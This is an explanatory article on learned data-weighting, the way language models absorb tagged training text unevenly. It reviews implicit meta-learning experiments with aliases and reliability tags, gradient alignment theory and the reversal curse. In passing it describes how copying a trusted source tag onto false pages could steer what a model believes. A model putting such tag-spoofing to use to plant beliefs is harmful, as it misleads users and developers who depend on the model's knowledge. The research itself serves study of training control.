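# Learned data-weighting and the control of AI systems: can training-time signals steer what a model internalises?

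## What a model takes from its training data, and what could steer it

Learned data-weighting is a machine-learning model's tendency, acquired during training, to absorb some training texts more than others because of features in the texts, such as a web address at the top of a page or a string that marks the page's source. No developer sets this weighting. This matters to AI safety because language models take most of their knowledge from text that nobody has checked line by line. If a mark on a text changes how much of it a model absorbs, whoever controls the mark has some influence over what the model treats as true.

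Suppose a model's training data include an encyclopedia page stating "bgn is Charles Darwin" and an anonymous forum post stating "qwe is Marie Curie". Neither short name means anything elsewhere, so only the source gives a clue to whether each statement is true. A person who knew the two sites would probably believe the encyclopedia and doubt the forum. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that language models can also absorb some statements more than others. After suitable training, their models absorbed more from statements marked with random strings that had earlier accompanied true statements. The Darwin and Curie example, with Wikipedia and 4chan as the two sites, comes from Krasheninnikov's July 2024 thread of the same title.

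### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written together as θ. Training changes θ so that the tokens that really do come next get higher probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model is doing. For a text x made of tokens x₀, x₁ and so on, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, write it as

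ℓ(x; θ) = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

If the model gives "Charles" a probability of 1 per cent after "bgn is", that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 10 per cent it would add 2.3.

The gradient of the loss, g(x), is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A gradient step moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η g(x)

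The step size η, also called the learning rate, is small. In practice each step uses a batch of many texts and follows the average of their gradients.

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large and mixed body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers publish their training recipe. The model's 7-billion-parameter version was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 1.5 million steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Web pages supplied 76 per cent of the tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04 per cent. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller set of texts, often for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

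A single page has a measurable effect on a model, even though it is a very small part of such a batch. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of an earlier OLMo model and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Each passage filled part of one sequence in a batch of up to 2,048. At each training step, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the right words in related sentences. This probability rose sharply after each exposure and fell again as the model trained on other text. It rose most for sentences copied from the passage, less for paraphrases, and least for sentences that combined several of the passage's statements. Knowledge built up because the passages were repeated before the last gain had faded entirely. A 7-billion-parameter model gained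 more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but models further along in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

A model can also use text in its prompt, the input it receives when in use. This in-context use does not change the parameters, so the model loses the information when the text is removed. Information from training has to remain in the parameters until the model uses it to answer a question.

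How well a model uses facts can depend heavily on whether they are in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. When the training sentences put the name before the description, they asked the model for the name given the description. The model was almost always right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after plain fine-tuning. When the facts formed part of a larger consistent body of knowledge, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on such reversals, and adding the model's own in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data closed most of the gap between the two methods. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) treats both methods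 as kinds of memory and distinguishes the information a memory stores from the part the model uses when it answers.

The difference matters in practice for source labels. A model with the forum post in its prompt sees the claim alongside the forum's name and can discount the claim on the spot. When someone later asks a trained model about qwe, neither the post nor the forum's name is in the prompt, so any discount must have happened during training or left some trace in the parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with the marked statements placed directly before the questions. The model learned to rely on statements with the good mark and ignore the others, which is ordinary in-context learning and required no change in how it absorbs text.

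A model internalises a text, in the sense they use, if it treats the content as true when answering related questions. Their example is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model that has internalised it would send a visitor to Rome, while one that can only recite it might still give directions to Paris. So completing "bgn is" with "Charles Darwin" is weak evidence of internalisation, and answering "scientist" when asked what bgn did is better evidence. They acknowledge that the definition is informal. Internalisation also comes in degrees, and the reversal results show that the degree depends partly on which question one asks.

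### Three ways to favour some data

The oldest way to make a model learn more from good text is for the developer to decide how much each text counts. In symbols, training then lowers the weighted sum

L = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on text i and wᵢ is its weight. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1; *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) accordingly describes data selection as a "hard version" of reweighting. Repeating a text seven times is much like giving it a weight of 7. *Olmo 3* shows both at work: in one example schedule the developers discard the lowest 40 per cent of web text by quality score and repeat the top 5 per cent seven times. Weights can also apply to whole subject areas, a case that *DataFlex* (2026) places in the same framework, and they can change during a run. The method in *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) leaves the mix of texts alone and keeps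 adjusting the weight of each domain, giving more to domains on which the loss is already low.

Developers do not have to choose the weights by hand. Calian and colleagues trained a separate 50-million-parameter model to score texts, adjusting it so that language models trained on the weighted data would do better on held-out text. The scoring model learned to give lower scores to text with garbled encoding or scanning errors, and filtering by its scores reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance by up to 46.6 per cent. The learned weights are still explicit and separate from the language model, so a developer can look up any document's score before training on it.

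Another approach weights all documents equally but labels each with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) object that language models "process all content as equivalent samples", whether a joke or a biography. For the first 90 per cent of pretraining, they put each document's web domain before its text and counted the loss only on the text, so that the model learned what tends to follow a given address. Adding an address to a prompt can then change how the model answers. On a test of common-sense questions, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site before the question and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan. This is evidence that the model tied different ways of answering to different sites, but it doesn't show whether the model had absorbed the forum's claims any less.

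In learned data-weighting, the model itself comes to absorb some texts more than others. Every text has the same weight in the loss, and the person asking the question supplies no label. Learned data-weighting is easily confused with conditioning on a label, because a label may well be the feature that triggers it. Krasheninnikov distinguishes the two in his thread. A model might learn that one tag means "is" and another means "isn't", and use those meanings while the tag is in view, without changing how it updates on the tagged text. Anyone claiming learned data-weighting has to show and explain a change in that updating.

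### The effective weight of a document

There is a simple way to make "absorbs more" precise. Let d be a training document, such as the encyclopedia page, and let q be a question about bgn together with its right answer. The model takes one step on d, so its parameters change by −η g(d). For a small step, the loss on q changes almost in a straight line, by an amount equal to its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

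ℓ(q; θ′) − ℓ(q; θ) ≈ g(q) · (θ′ − θ) = −η g(q) · g(d)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the total is positive, a step on d also helps with q. If it is negative, the step hurts, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on q to first order in η. The error is of order η².

Suppose the developer gives d an explicit weight w. The step becomes −η w g(d), and the change in the loss on q becomes −η w g(q) · g(d). Because w multiplies the dot product, doubling either has the same effect on the loss on q. In this sense, the dot product is an effective weight of d for q that nobody set.

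It has two sources, since the product equals the lengths of g(q) and g(d) multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. In a hypothetical example, two documents make the same kind of statement under different source labels. The question's gradient has length 2, each document's gradient has length 3, and η = 0.01. Earlier training has left the model in a state where the cosine is 0.10 under the trusted label and 0.02 under the other.

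| Label on the document | Cosine | Dot product | Change in loss on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10 | 2 × 3 × 0.10 = 0.60 | −0.006 |
| Distrusted | 0.02 | 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.12 | −0.0012 |

The trusted document has five times the effect of the other, so a developer would have to give the other a weight of 5 to match it. A single step on either document has a tiny effect. If the right answer began with a probability of 10 per cent, one step would raise it to about 10.06 per cent with the trusted document and 10.01 per cent with the other. After a hundred such steps, if the dot products stayed the same, the probabilities would be about 18 and 11 per cent.

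Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to trace a model's predictions back to the training examples behind them. When they tested it on a 240,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Because the network was so small, this result is only limited evidence about large language models. The formula is still in use; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same rule for interpreting its sign.

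Applying it takes some care. In a batch of b texts, each contributes only 1/b of the step. Most language models also train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter and carry part of it over to later steps, so we have to use the actual parameter change in place of −η g(d). The dot product also holds for only one moment in training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) splits the influence of one example on another into several factors. In a digit-recognition example, the factor for how similar the two look to the model stayed fairly stable during training. In a separate example, on "zig-zag" learning paths, the factor that supplies the size and direction of the change drifted over time. Most importantly, a document has no single effective weight, because the same page can have a large weight for one question about bgn and almost none for another.

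### Learning how to learn

Because the dot product depends on θ, earlier training can change how much a model will take from later texts. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The best-known designed version is MAML, introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) to make a model "easy to fine-tune". In MAML's inner loop, the model takes a trial step on a few examples of a task. In the outer loop, the algorithm measures the loss after that step on other examples of the same task, then adjusts the starting parameters to reduce that loss. Over many tasks, it finds starting parameters from which one or two steps on a task reduce the loss a lot.

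By the approximation above, the outer-loop loss after the trial step is roughly the loss before it, minus the step size times the dot product of the gradients on the two sets of examples. MAML therefore favours parameters at which learning from one set helps with the other. Ordinary training has no outer loop and does not measure how well the model will learn later. Learned data-weighting can still arise from ordinary gradient steps alone, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning (IML).

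### What control would mean

Here, control over what a model internalises requires that a person can predict and choose what the model absorbs, and that other people cannot do the same unnoticed. Explicit weights partly meet this requirement because they exist in a file before training starts, where a colleague can inspect them. They still don't let anyone predict exactly which claims the model will later act on. Learned weights exist only as a property of the model's parameters, so someone has to train the model on marked texts and then ask it questions to find out what they are. A result for one kind of question may not hold for another.

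In their paper's impact statement, Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote that teaching models which sources are reliable could be "hugely useful" against misinformation. They also warned that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings, which seem to support one another, could teach a model to trust the wrong sources, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer who tags ten thousand checked pages as reliable has full control only if the tag increases how much the model absorbs from them by a predictable amount, including on questions nobody tried beforehand, and if someone would notice a stranger copying the tag onto a false page.

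## The experiment in which models learned to favour text marked as useful

*Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested for learned data-weighting by teaching a language model made-up names for famous people. It was the first version of a paper on implicit meta-learning, and the final version, with more tests, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The models in the final version all date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has 7 billion parameters.

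### The people, the aliases and the tags

The team started from a database of 2.23 million notable people and kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers. They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced exact dates with centuries or decades, so 1812 became "19 century" and 1923 became "1920s". An exact birthday would identify Alexander the Great almost as well as his name, and a definition would then be of little use to the model.

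They replaced each name with an alias, a random string of five characters (three in the paper's printed examples). An alias definition consists of a tag (a random six-character string), the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The team avoided the word "define" because the model would already have learned from pretraining how definitions work. The experiment also worked when a fuller sentence followed the tag: "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

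Nothing in the outside world makes xyz Cleopatra. A definition counts as true if the right answers to questions about the alias are that person's answers, and false if they belong to someone else. The 2023 version divided the 4,000 people at random into seven groups:

| Group | People | Definition in training | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, reliable tag | 1,000 | True | Five per person |
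| First stage, unreliable tag | 1,000 | False | Five per person |
| Alias without a definition | 400 | None | Five per person |
| Real name kept | 400 | None | Five per person |
| Second stage, reliable tag | 400 | True | None |
| Second stage, unreliable tag | 400 | True | None |
| Alias absent from training | 400 | None | None |

### Four aliases through two stages

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each definition was a separate training text, as was each question with its answer. The team padded each text to 64 tokens instead of packing several into one sequence, so the model never saw a definition and a question about the same alias in the same sequence.

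In the first stage, the definition of the alias xyz carries the reliable tag and gives the name Cleopatra. Five other training texts contain questions about xyz with answers that are true of Cleopatra, such as a birth in the 1st century BC. A model that has absorbed the definition can use facts it has already learned about Cleopatra to predict those answers. The definition of abc carries the unreliable tag and gives the name Socrates, but the answers about abc describe a person who lived in the 19th century, so a model that absorbed this definition would predict them less well. The same pattern holds for all 1,000 aliases of each kind, so the tag always indicates whether a definition helps predict the answers.

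The second stage contains definitions of new aliases and no questions. One definition has the reliable tag and links bgn to Charles Darwin, and another has the unreliable tag and links qwe to Marie Curie. Neither the aliases nor the two scientists appeared in the first stage, and this time both definitions are true. The model is trained only to predict the definitions. The team then asks all six questions about each alias, with no tag in the prompt.

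The first stage made 20 passes over its data (roughly 1,250 steps) and the second made 10 (about 40 steps), with 256 texts in each batch. A full run took about six hours on a single data-centre GPU, so repeating the experiment takes little compute.

### What the model had absorbed

The team scored answers by exact match, the share of questions for which the model's answer matched an accepted one. After the first stage, they tested the model on the sixth question about each person, which they had kept out of training. Compared with aliases that had no definition, the model did better on those with true definitions and slightly worse on those with false ones. It had therefore absorbed some of the false definitions' content, even though this made its answers less accurate.

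After the second stage, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases like bgn than about aliases like qwe. This held over 20 runs, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of the people, so a lucky choice of string cannot explain the difference. The authors call the differences small but statistically significant, and report their sizes only in graphs. Exact-match scores are also hard to convert into the share of definitions the model absorbed. Even for aliases absent from training, the score was well above zero, because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers and the model can sometimes guess correctly.

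In a stricter test, the team asked the model directly who an alias referred to, using four kinds of question that had not appeared in training, such as "What is the name of xyz?" Guessing helps very little here, and the gap between the two tags was considerably larger. The test also showed that the model had worked out little for itself in the first stage. It never named the real person behind a falsely defined alias, although it had seen five answers about that person.

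The gap in the second stage can't come from memory of old facts, because the model had seen nothing about bgn or qwe before. The model also can't have read the tag off the prompt at test time. The training losses for the two kinds of definition were nearly identical, which counts against the explanation that the model learned the lines with the unreliable tag less thoroughly. It could predict both lines about equally well, but after the first stage, bgn's definition had a larger effective weight when the model answered other questions about bgn than qwe's definition had for questions about qwe. The tag may change what the model stores or what it later retrieves, and the scores alone don't distinguish between the two.

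To test whether the random tags had just come to mean "is" and "isn't", the team fine-tuned a model only on second-stage definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the team asked it for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as the person's country. These words therefore reproduced only part of the tags' effect.

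The effect was about as significant when the team mixed all the data into a single stage, so the two separate stages are not essential either. They consider this version less clean because the model is still learning what the tags indicate while it learns the new definitions.

### How accurate a tag has to be

Few real sources are always right or always wrong. To imitate this, the team added false definitions tagged as reliable and true definitions tagged as unreliable to the first stage. They kept the share of reliable-tag definitions that were true equal to the share of unreliable-tag definitions that were false, and called this share α.

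At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model treated them alike, absorbing definitions according to whether the questions supported them. As α rose, so did the difference in how strongly the model absorbed definitions with each tag. At α = 0.95 the tag mattered more than the evidence about individual aliases. On "who is xyz?" questions, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag.

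Each of these false definitions carries a tag that is right 95 per cent of the time, so it is reasonable to believe the definition at first. But the training data also contain five answers about the same alias that describe somebody else. A careful reader who had been told that the alias meant Socrates would reject the definition on seeing that the person lived in the 19th century. The model mostly followed the tag. A model can therefore learn the occasional errors of a very reliable source, even when other training data contradict them.

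In *Taken out of context*, a separate team (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dependence on accuracy in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached, and the researchers set how often these agreed with TechNews. They then asked the fine-tuned model what the other 20 chatbots did.

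When TechNews had been right every time, the model gave the TechNews description for 98 per cent of the chatbots. The figure was 100 per cent when TechNews had been right nine times in ten, and 92 per cent when it had been right three times in four. When both sources had been right half the time, it was 60 per cent, close to an even split.

These effects look much larger than those in the alias experiment, but the task was easier. The two sources contradicted each other about every chatbot, and the model only had to repeat one of the two descriptions. It could succeed by learning that descriptions without a source usually match TechNews. The team also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, but they call those early results inconclusive. So their main result is good evidence that models learn which source has been accurate, but weaker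 evidence that they internalise more of what that source states.

### Word order and the reversal curse

In the results so far, each definition gave the tag first, then the alias, then the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the other five orders. In the three orders that put the name before the alias, neither the tag nor the truth of the definition affected how the models answered direct questions about the name.

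This agrees with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot supply A when given B. Lampinen and colleagues also saw this failure after fine-tuning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as the composer of a work called "Abyssal Melodies". They gave the model each description and asked for the name. The model was right 96.7 per cent of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the same data. Adding paraphrases to the training data did not help, nor did adding extra facts stated in both orders. GPT-4, without any fine-tuning, could name a parent of a real celebrity 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent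 only 33 per cent of the time.

Newer models trained in the ordinary way still have this weakness. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, answered almost no reversed questions correctly, even though its fine-tuning data gave many other facts in both directions. Training the model to restore hidden words in a passage raised accuracy to 45 per cent on questions about invented celebrities. The gain disappeared if the hidden words never included the name that the reversed question asks for. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately.

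Two other papers attribute the cause to the order of the text. In the controlled tests of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models had learned inverse relations well enough, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves the block needed for reversed questions at zero.

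The test questions in the alias experiment contain the alias and ask about the person. A definition with the alias first trains the model to go from alias to person, as the questions require, while one with the name first trains it to go from person to alias. A model that has internalised "bgn is Charles Darwin" well enough to answer questions about bgn would therefore probably fail if asked which alias stands for Darwin.

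The position of the tag also matters. When the tag came last, after the alias and then the name, it had no significant effect on direct questions about the name and a weaker but statistically clear effect on the six ordinary questions (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸). A left-to-right model predicts the name before it reaches the tag, so the tag can't change the part of the loss that comes from the name. It can only have an effect through the model's prediction of the tag itself. This suggests that a source label at the foot of a page would have much less effect than the same label at the top, although the experiment used only single lines, not full pages.

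The order with the name first, the alias second and the tag last gave a puzzling result. The tag seemed to affect answers to the ordinary questions, even though the truth of the first-stage definitions did not. During the second stage, scores fell for aliases with the unreliable tag and for aliases absent from training, which did not happen in the other name-first orders. The authors suspect that this result has a different cause.

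### Other models and other tasks

The effect grew with model size in the Pythia family, where it was visible from 1 billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama2-7B and in the larger models of the GPT-Neo family. However, a model can only benefit from "xyz is Cleopatra" if it already knows something about Cleopatra, and larger models know more. We therefore can't tell from the trend whether larger models are better at learning from tags or simply get more use out of the definitions.

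A second data set partly supports the knowledge explanation. It contains four questions about each of 6,900 books, films and other creative works, and it was harder for the models. Pythia-2.8B showed the effect on every type of question, but the gap on ordinary questions seemed smaller than it was for famous people. Of the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed the effect.

The results for T5-3B are mixed. T5 reads an input with one part of the network and writes an output with another, so the team split each definition, using the tag and alias as the input and the name as the target output. In two-stage training on famous people, the second-stage tag effect was clear, but the first-stage difference between true and false definitions was barely visible. Neither appeared on creative works. Single-stage training seemed to produce the tag effect on both data sets, but accuracy was falling at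 the time, and the authors write that "it is not clear what is actually going on". T5 also scored close to zero on every direct question about names. These results add little support for the claim that the effect holds across types of language model.

Batch size made a large difference to the effect. The team trained Pythia-1B on all the data in a single stage, using batches of different sizes, until the model stopped improving. The effect mostly weakened as batches grew, and it practically disappeared when every step used the whole data set. The trend may reverse at batches of 32 texts, but this is uncertain with only five runs per size. The dependence on batch size is a clue to the cause of the effect. It also means that a developer could change how much a model relies on source tags by adjusting batch size, which is usually chosen for speed and stability.

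All these models had been pretrained, so the team also built a task that needs no knowledge of the world. Each of 8,000 aliases stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether the alias's number appeared in a list of eight. They trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch, first on definitions with questions and then on new definitions alone. Across 50 runs, it still answered better about new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The first stage had 12 questions for each alias. With more questions, accuracy could easily reach 99 per cent, but true definitions then stopped making a difference in either stage, presumably because the model could work out the numbers from the questions alone. If so, a tag may gain influence only when the text beside it gives the model information it can't easily get elsewhere.

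The last variation used images instead of text, with a 28.6-million-parameter convolutional network. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits that stood for a grid of letters. In a definition, the network had to give all nine letters, and a pattern of black and white squares along the top of the image served as the tag. In a question, the network had to give the letter for one highlighted digit. With at least 50 aliases, the network did much better on new grids whose definitions had the reliable pattern, and the effect grew with the number of aliases.

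The authors conclude from this range of settings that the effect may be a general property of training by small gradient steps. The number and image tasks show that the effect can occur without pretraining or language. But they designed both tasks to copy the structure of the original experiment, with one mark that always appears with useful examples and another that always appears with misleading ones. The tasks are therefore weak evidence about web text, where the marks are numerous and only loosely tied to accuracy.

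### Trusting one source or discounting the other

A gap between the two tags could arise because the model absorbs more than usual from definitions with the reliable tag, or less than usual from those with the unreliable tag. To distinguish these explanations, the team included some definitions in the second stage with a third tag. This tag had not appeared in the first stage, so the model had not learned whether it was reliable.

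After two-stage training, the model did better on direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?", when the definitions had the never-seen tag than when they had the reliable one. If the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have absorbed the definitions with that tag more.

This result fits poorly with the simplest account of the experiment, in which a source with a good record gains extra influence. It fits better with the idea that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag, but that doesn't explain why the other known tag also did worse than a new one. The first stage, in which half of all tagged definitions were false, may have taught the model to make somewhat less use of any line starting with a tag it knew, and much less if the tag was the unreliable one. Another possibility is that an unfamiliar string at the start of a line leads to larger changes in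 the parameters, whatever the line states.

The order also depends on whether training happens in one stage or two. When the team trained on all the data in a single stage, definitions with the reliable tag ranked above those whose tag had no record. Pretraining is more like single-stage training, because a model is trained on new claims from a source while it is still learning how accurate that source is. That is some reason to expect real trust to develop in pretraining, but the two kinds of learning may interact in single-stage training too.

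*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the whole effect as inference. On this view, the model forms a hypothesis about a source's reliability based on whether its statements turned out to be true. The single-stage result is consistent with this, but the two-stage result fits less easily, since a source with no record should then fall between one that was always right and one that was always wrong.

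The difference matters to anyone hoping to steer a model with labels. A tag that only reduces how much a model learns from tagged text can protect it from a source known to be bad, but it gives checked pages no advantage over pages from a source new to the model.

### Open questions and later work by the authors

The authors have no conclusive explanation of the effect, and they used only toy data sets. Their informal notion of internalisation is also a problem, because the size of the effect, and sometimes its existence, depends on whether one asks for a name or an attribute. In the 2024 thread about the paper, Krasheninnikov asked whether implicit meta-learning can be separated from more "mundane" forms of generalisation, and whether it would occur in a very different learning system such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

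Dmitrii Krasheninnikov's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), presents the effect again and stresses that it arises "even though the loss treats all statements identically". The thesis also reports that models keep a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions about 16,000 people under aliases, with different people in each stage. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish aliases from the first and last stages. It was right about 90 per cent of the time on aliases it had not been trained on. After some extra fine-tuning, the model itself could report an alias's stage with about 80 per cent accuracy.

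The trace weakened but persisted when the team trained the model for 30 more passes on all six data sets mixed together, which did not reward keeping the stages apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the team instead repeated one of the earlier data sets on its own, that set's aliases moved to the "most recent" end of the scale.

Timing cannot explain the gap between bgn and qwe, because the model learned both aliases in the same stage. The later experiment shows that models also retain information about when they learned a text, without being explicitly trained to. The authors point out that this could matter when a developer trains a model to replace an old belief with a new one, since the model may be able to tell which belief is newer. They did not test whether a model gives recent claims more or less weight because they are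 recent.

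## Why a tag might change what a model learns

In the second training stage, the definitions of bgn and qwe were both true, yet the model made more use of the one whose tag had earlier accompanied true definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is gradient alignment: earlier training may leave the model in a state where a gradient step on a definition with the reliable tag also helps it answer questions about the alias. The second is selective retrieval, in which the model stores all the definitions but looks up only those with the reliable tag. The third is that the tags may have come to mean "is" and "is not". These explanations can overlap, since gradient alignment concerns why training would produce the effect and selective retrieval concerns how the parameters might carry it out.

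### Why training might make gradients agree

A small gradient step on a definition lowers the loss on a question in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The tag effect therefore requires larger dot products for definitions with the reliable tag. Two mathematical results suggest that ordinary training can increase dot products between gradients even though its loss has no term for them.

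Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the basic training method, in which each step follows the gradient of one small batch. They proved that, on average and for small steps, this method behaves as if it were minimising the loss L plus a penalty:

L + (η/4m) Σ ‖gₖ‖²

Here m is the number of batches in one pass through the data, gₖ is the gradient on batch k, and ‖gₖ‖² is its squared length. If ḡ is the average of the batch gradients, the average squared length splits into two parts:

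(1/m) Σ ‖gₖ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + (1/m) Σ ‖gₖ − ḡ‖²

The part with ḡ alone measures how steep the loss is over the whole data set. The rest measures how much the batch gradients differ. Suppose a model has two parameters and the data form two batches. In one state of the model, both batch gradients are (1, 0). In another, they are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average gradient is (1, 0) in both states, but the average squared length of the batch gradients is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the first state, where the batch gradients are the same.

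This holds when the average gradient is the same in the two states. If the lengths are the same instead, the penalty doesn't depend on direction, because two gradients of length 1 incur the same penalty whether they are parallel or opposed. So the penalty favours short gradients as much as parallel ones.

Batch size affects only the disagreement part. For random batches of B texts from a data set of N, Smith and colleagues show that this part of the penalty is on average

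(η/4B) × (N − B)/(N − 1) × Γ

where Γ is the average squared distance between one text's gradient and ḡ. In a large data set, going from batches of 256 to batches of 512 roughly halves it. When every batch contains all the data, it is zero. If this penalty causes the tag effect, the effect should fade as batches grow.

Smith and colleagues tested their formula on a network that classifies small photographs. Adding the penalty to the loss by hand raised test accuracy at a low learning rate, and the best penalty strength equalled the best learning rate for ordinary training, as the formula predicts. However, the proof describes the average over all batch orders, not any single run. It also assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". Finally, it covers plain gradient descent, whereas Krasheninnikov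 and colleagues mostly used Adafactor, which rescales steps much as Adam does.

A more direct argument comes from Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. Suppose a model takes a step on batch 1 and then a step on batch 2, whose gradients at the starting point are g₁ and g₂. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg₁, so by the time of the second step, the gradient on batch 2 has changed to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The matrix H₂, called the Hessian, gives the rate at which g₂ changes as each parameter changes. The two steps together move the parameters by

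−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

In the opposite order, the last term would be η²H₁g₂. The average of the two orders is

(η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂) = (η²/2)∇(g₁ · g₂)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. On average, two successive steps have the same effect as one combined step, but also move the parameters slightly towards a larger dot product between the two steps' gradients. The term that produces this extra movement also appears in MAML, where it makes later learning fast, and in the proof by Smith and colleagues, where it is summed over every pair of batches. Successive steps raise these dot products relative to one long step on all the data, and shrink gradients relative to a perfectly smooth descent.

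Nichol and colleagues also give an example in which a model's answers don't show how it will learn. They trained a network on sine waves with random heights and shifts. Because the waves average to zero, a network that fits all of them at once learns to output zero everywhere. Their method, Reptile, repeatedly trains for several steps on one wave, then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. The network it produces also outputs roughly zero at first, but after 32 steps on ten points from a new wave, it reproduces the whole curve. Similarly, a language model could predict two kinds of definition equally well and still learn different amounts from them.

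Neither argument involves tags. Reptile takes successive steps on a single task, so it raises the dot products between gradients within that task. Ordinary training shuffles everything together, so the push towards agreement applies to all pairs of batches. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the difference between tags comes from the loss. When xyz is defined as Cleopatra and the answers about xyz describe Cleopatra, the gradients can align without raising the loss. When abc is defined as Socrates but the answers describe someone from the 19th century, a model for which learning one helped with the other would fit its training data worse. Training would then align gradients mainly where the reliable tag appears, and the alignment would extend to new definitions with that tag. This conjecture is reasonable, but nobody has derived it.

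### What the gradients showed

The team measured the gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any second-stage definition. For each second-stage alias, they compared the gradient of its definition with the gradients of the questions and answers about that alias, using all the model's parameters. Over ten runs, the cosine similarity and dot product between these gradients were higher for definitions with the reliable tag.

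This result places the difference in the model's state at the end of the first stage, where it must be if the model has learned to update differently. But the first-order formula already implies that if a small training step on one definition helps more with the questions than a step on another, its dot product must be larger. The measurement therefore mostly restates the tag effect in terms of gradients and doesn't explain why the gradients came to differ.

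A third measure, the squared distance between the two gradients, showed no such difference, or perhaps a slight one in the opposite direction. This matters because Γ, the quantity in the penalty, can be written as an average of squared distances between gradients. The team attributes the result to definitions with the reliable tag having longer gradients. The squared distance between vectors a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b, so longer gradients can be just as far apart even when they are better aligned. With invented numbers, two gradients of length 3 and cosine 0.02 have a squared distance of 17.6. Two gradients of length 3.2 and cosine 0.10 point in more similar directions, but their squared distance is 18.4.

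The question gradients also appeared longer for aliases in the reliable-tag group. This may be chance, since the questions carry no tag and the model had not yet seen any of these aliases, so nothing should distinguish the two groups. For first-stage aliases, which the model had trained on, all three measures favoured the reliable tag. The pattern the penalty predicts is therefore present in the training data, but only part of it carries over to new definitions.

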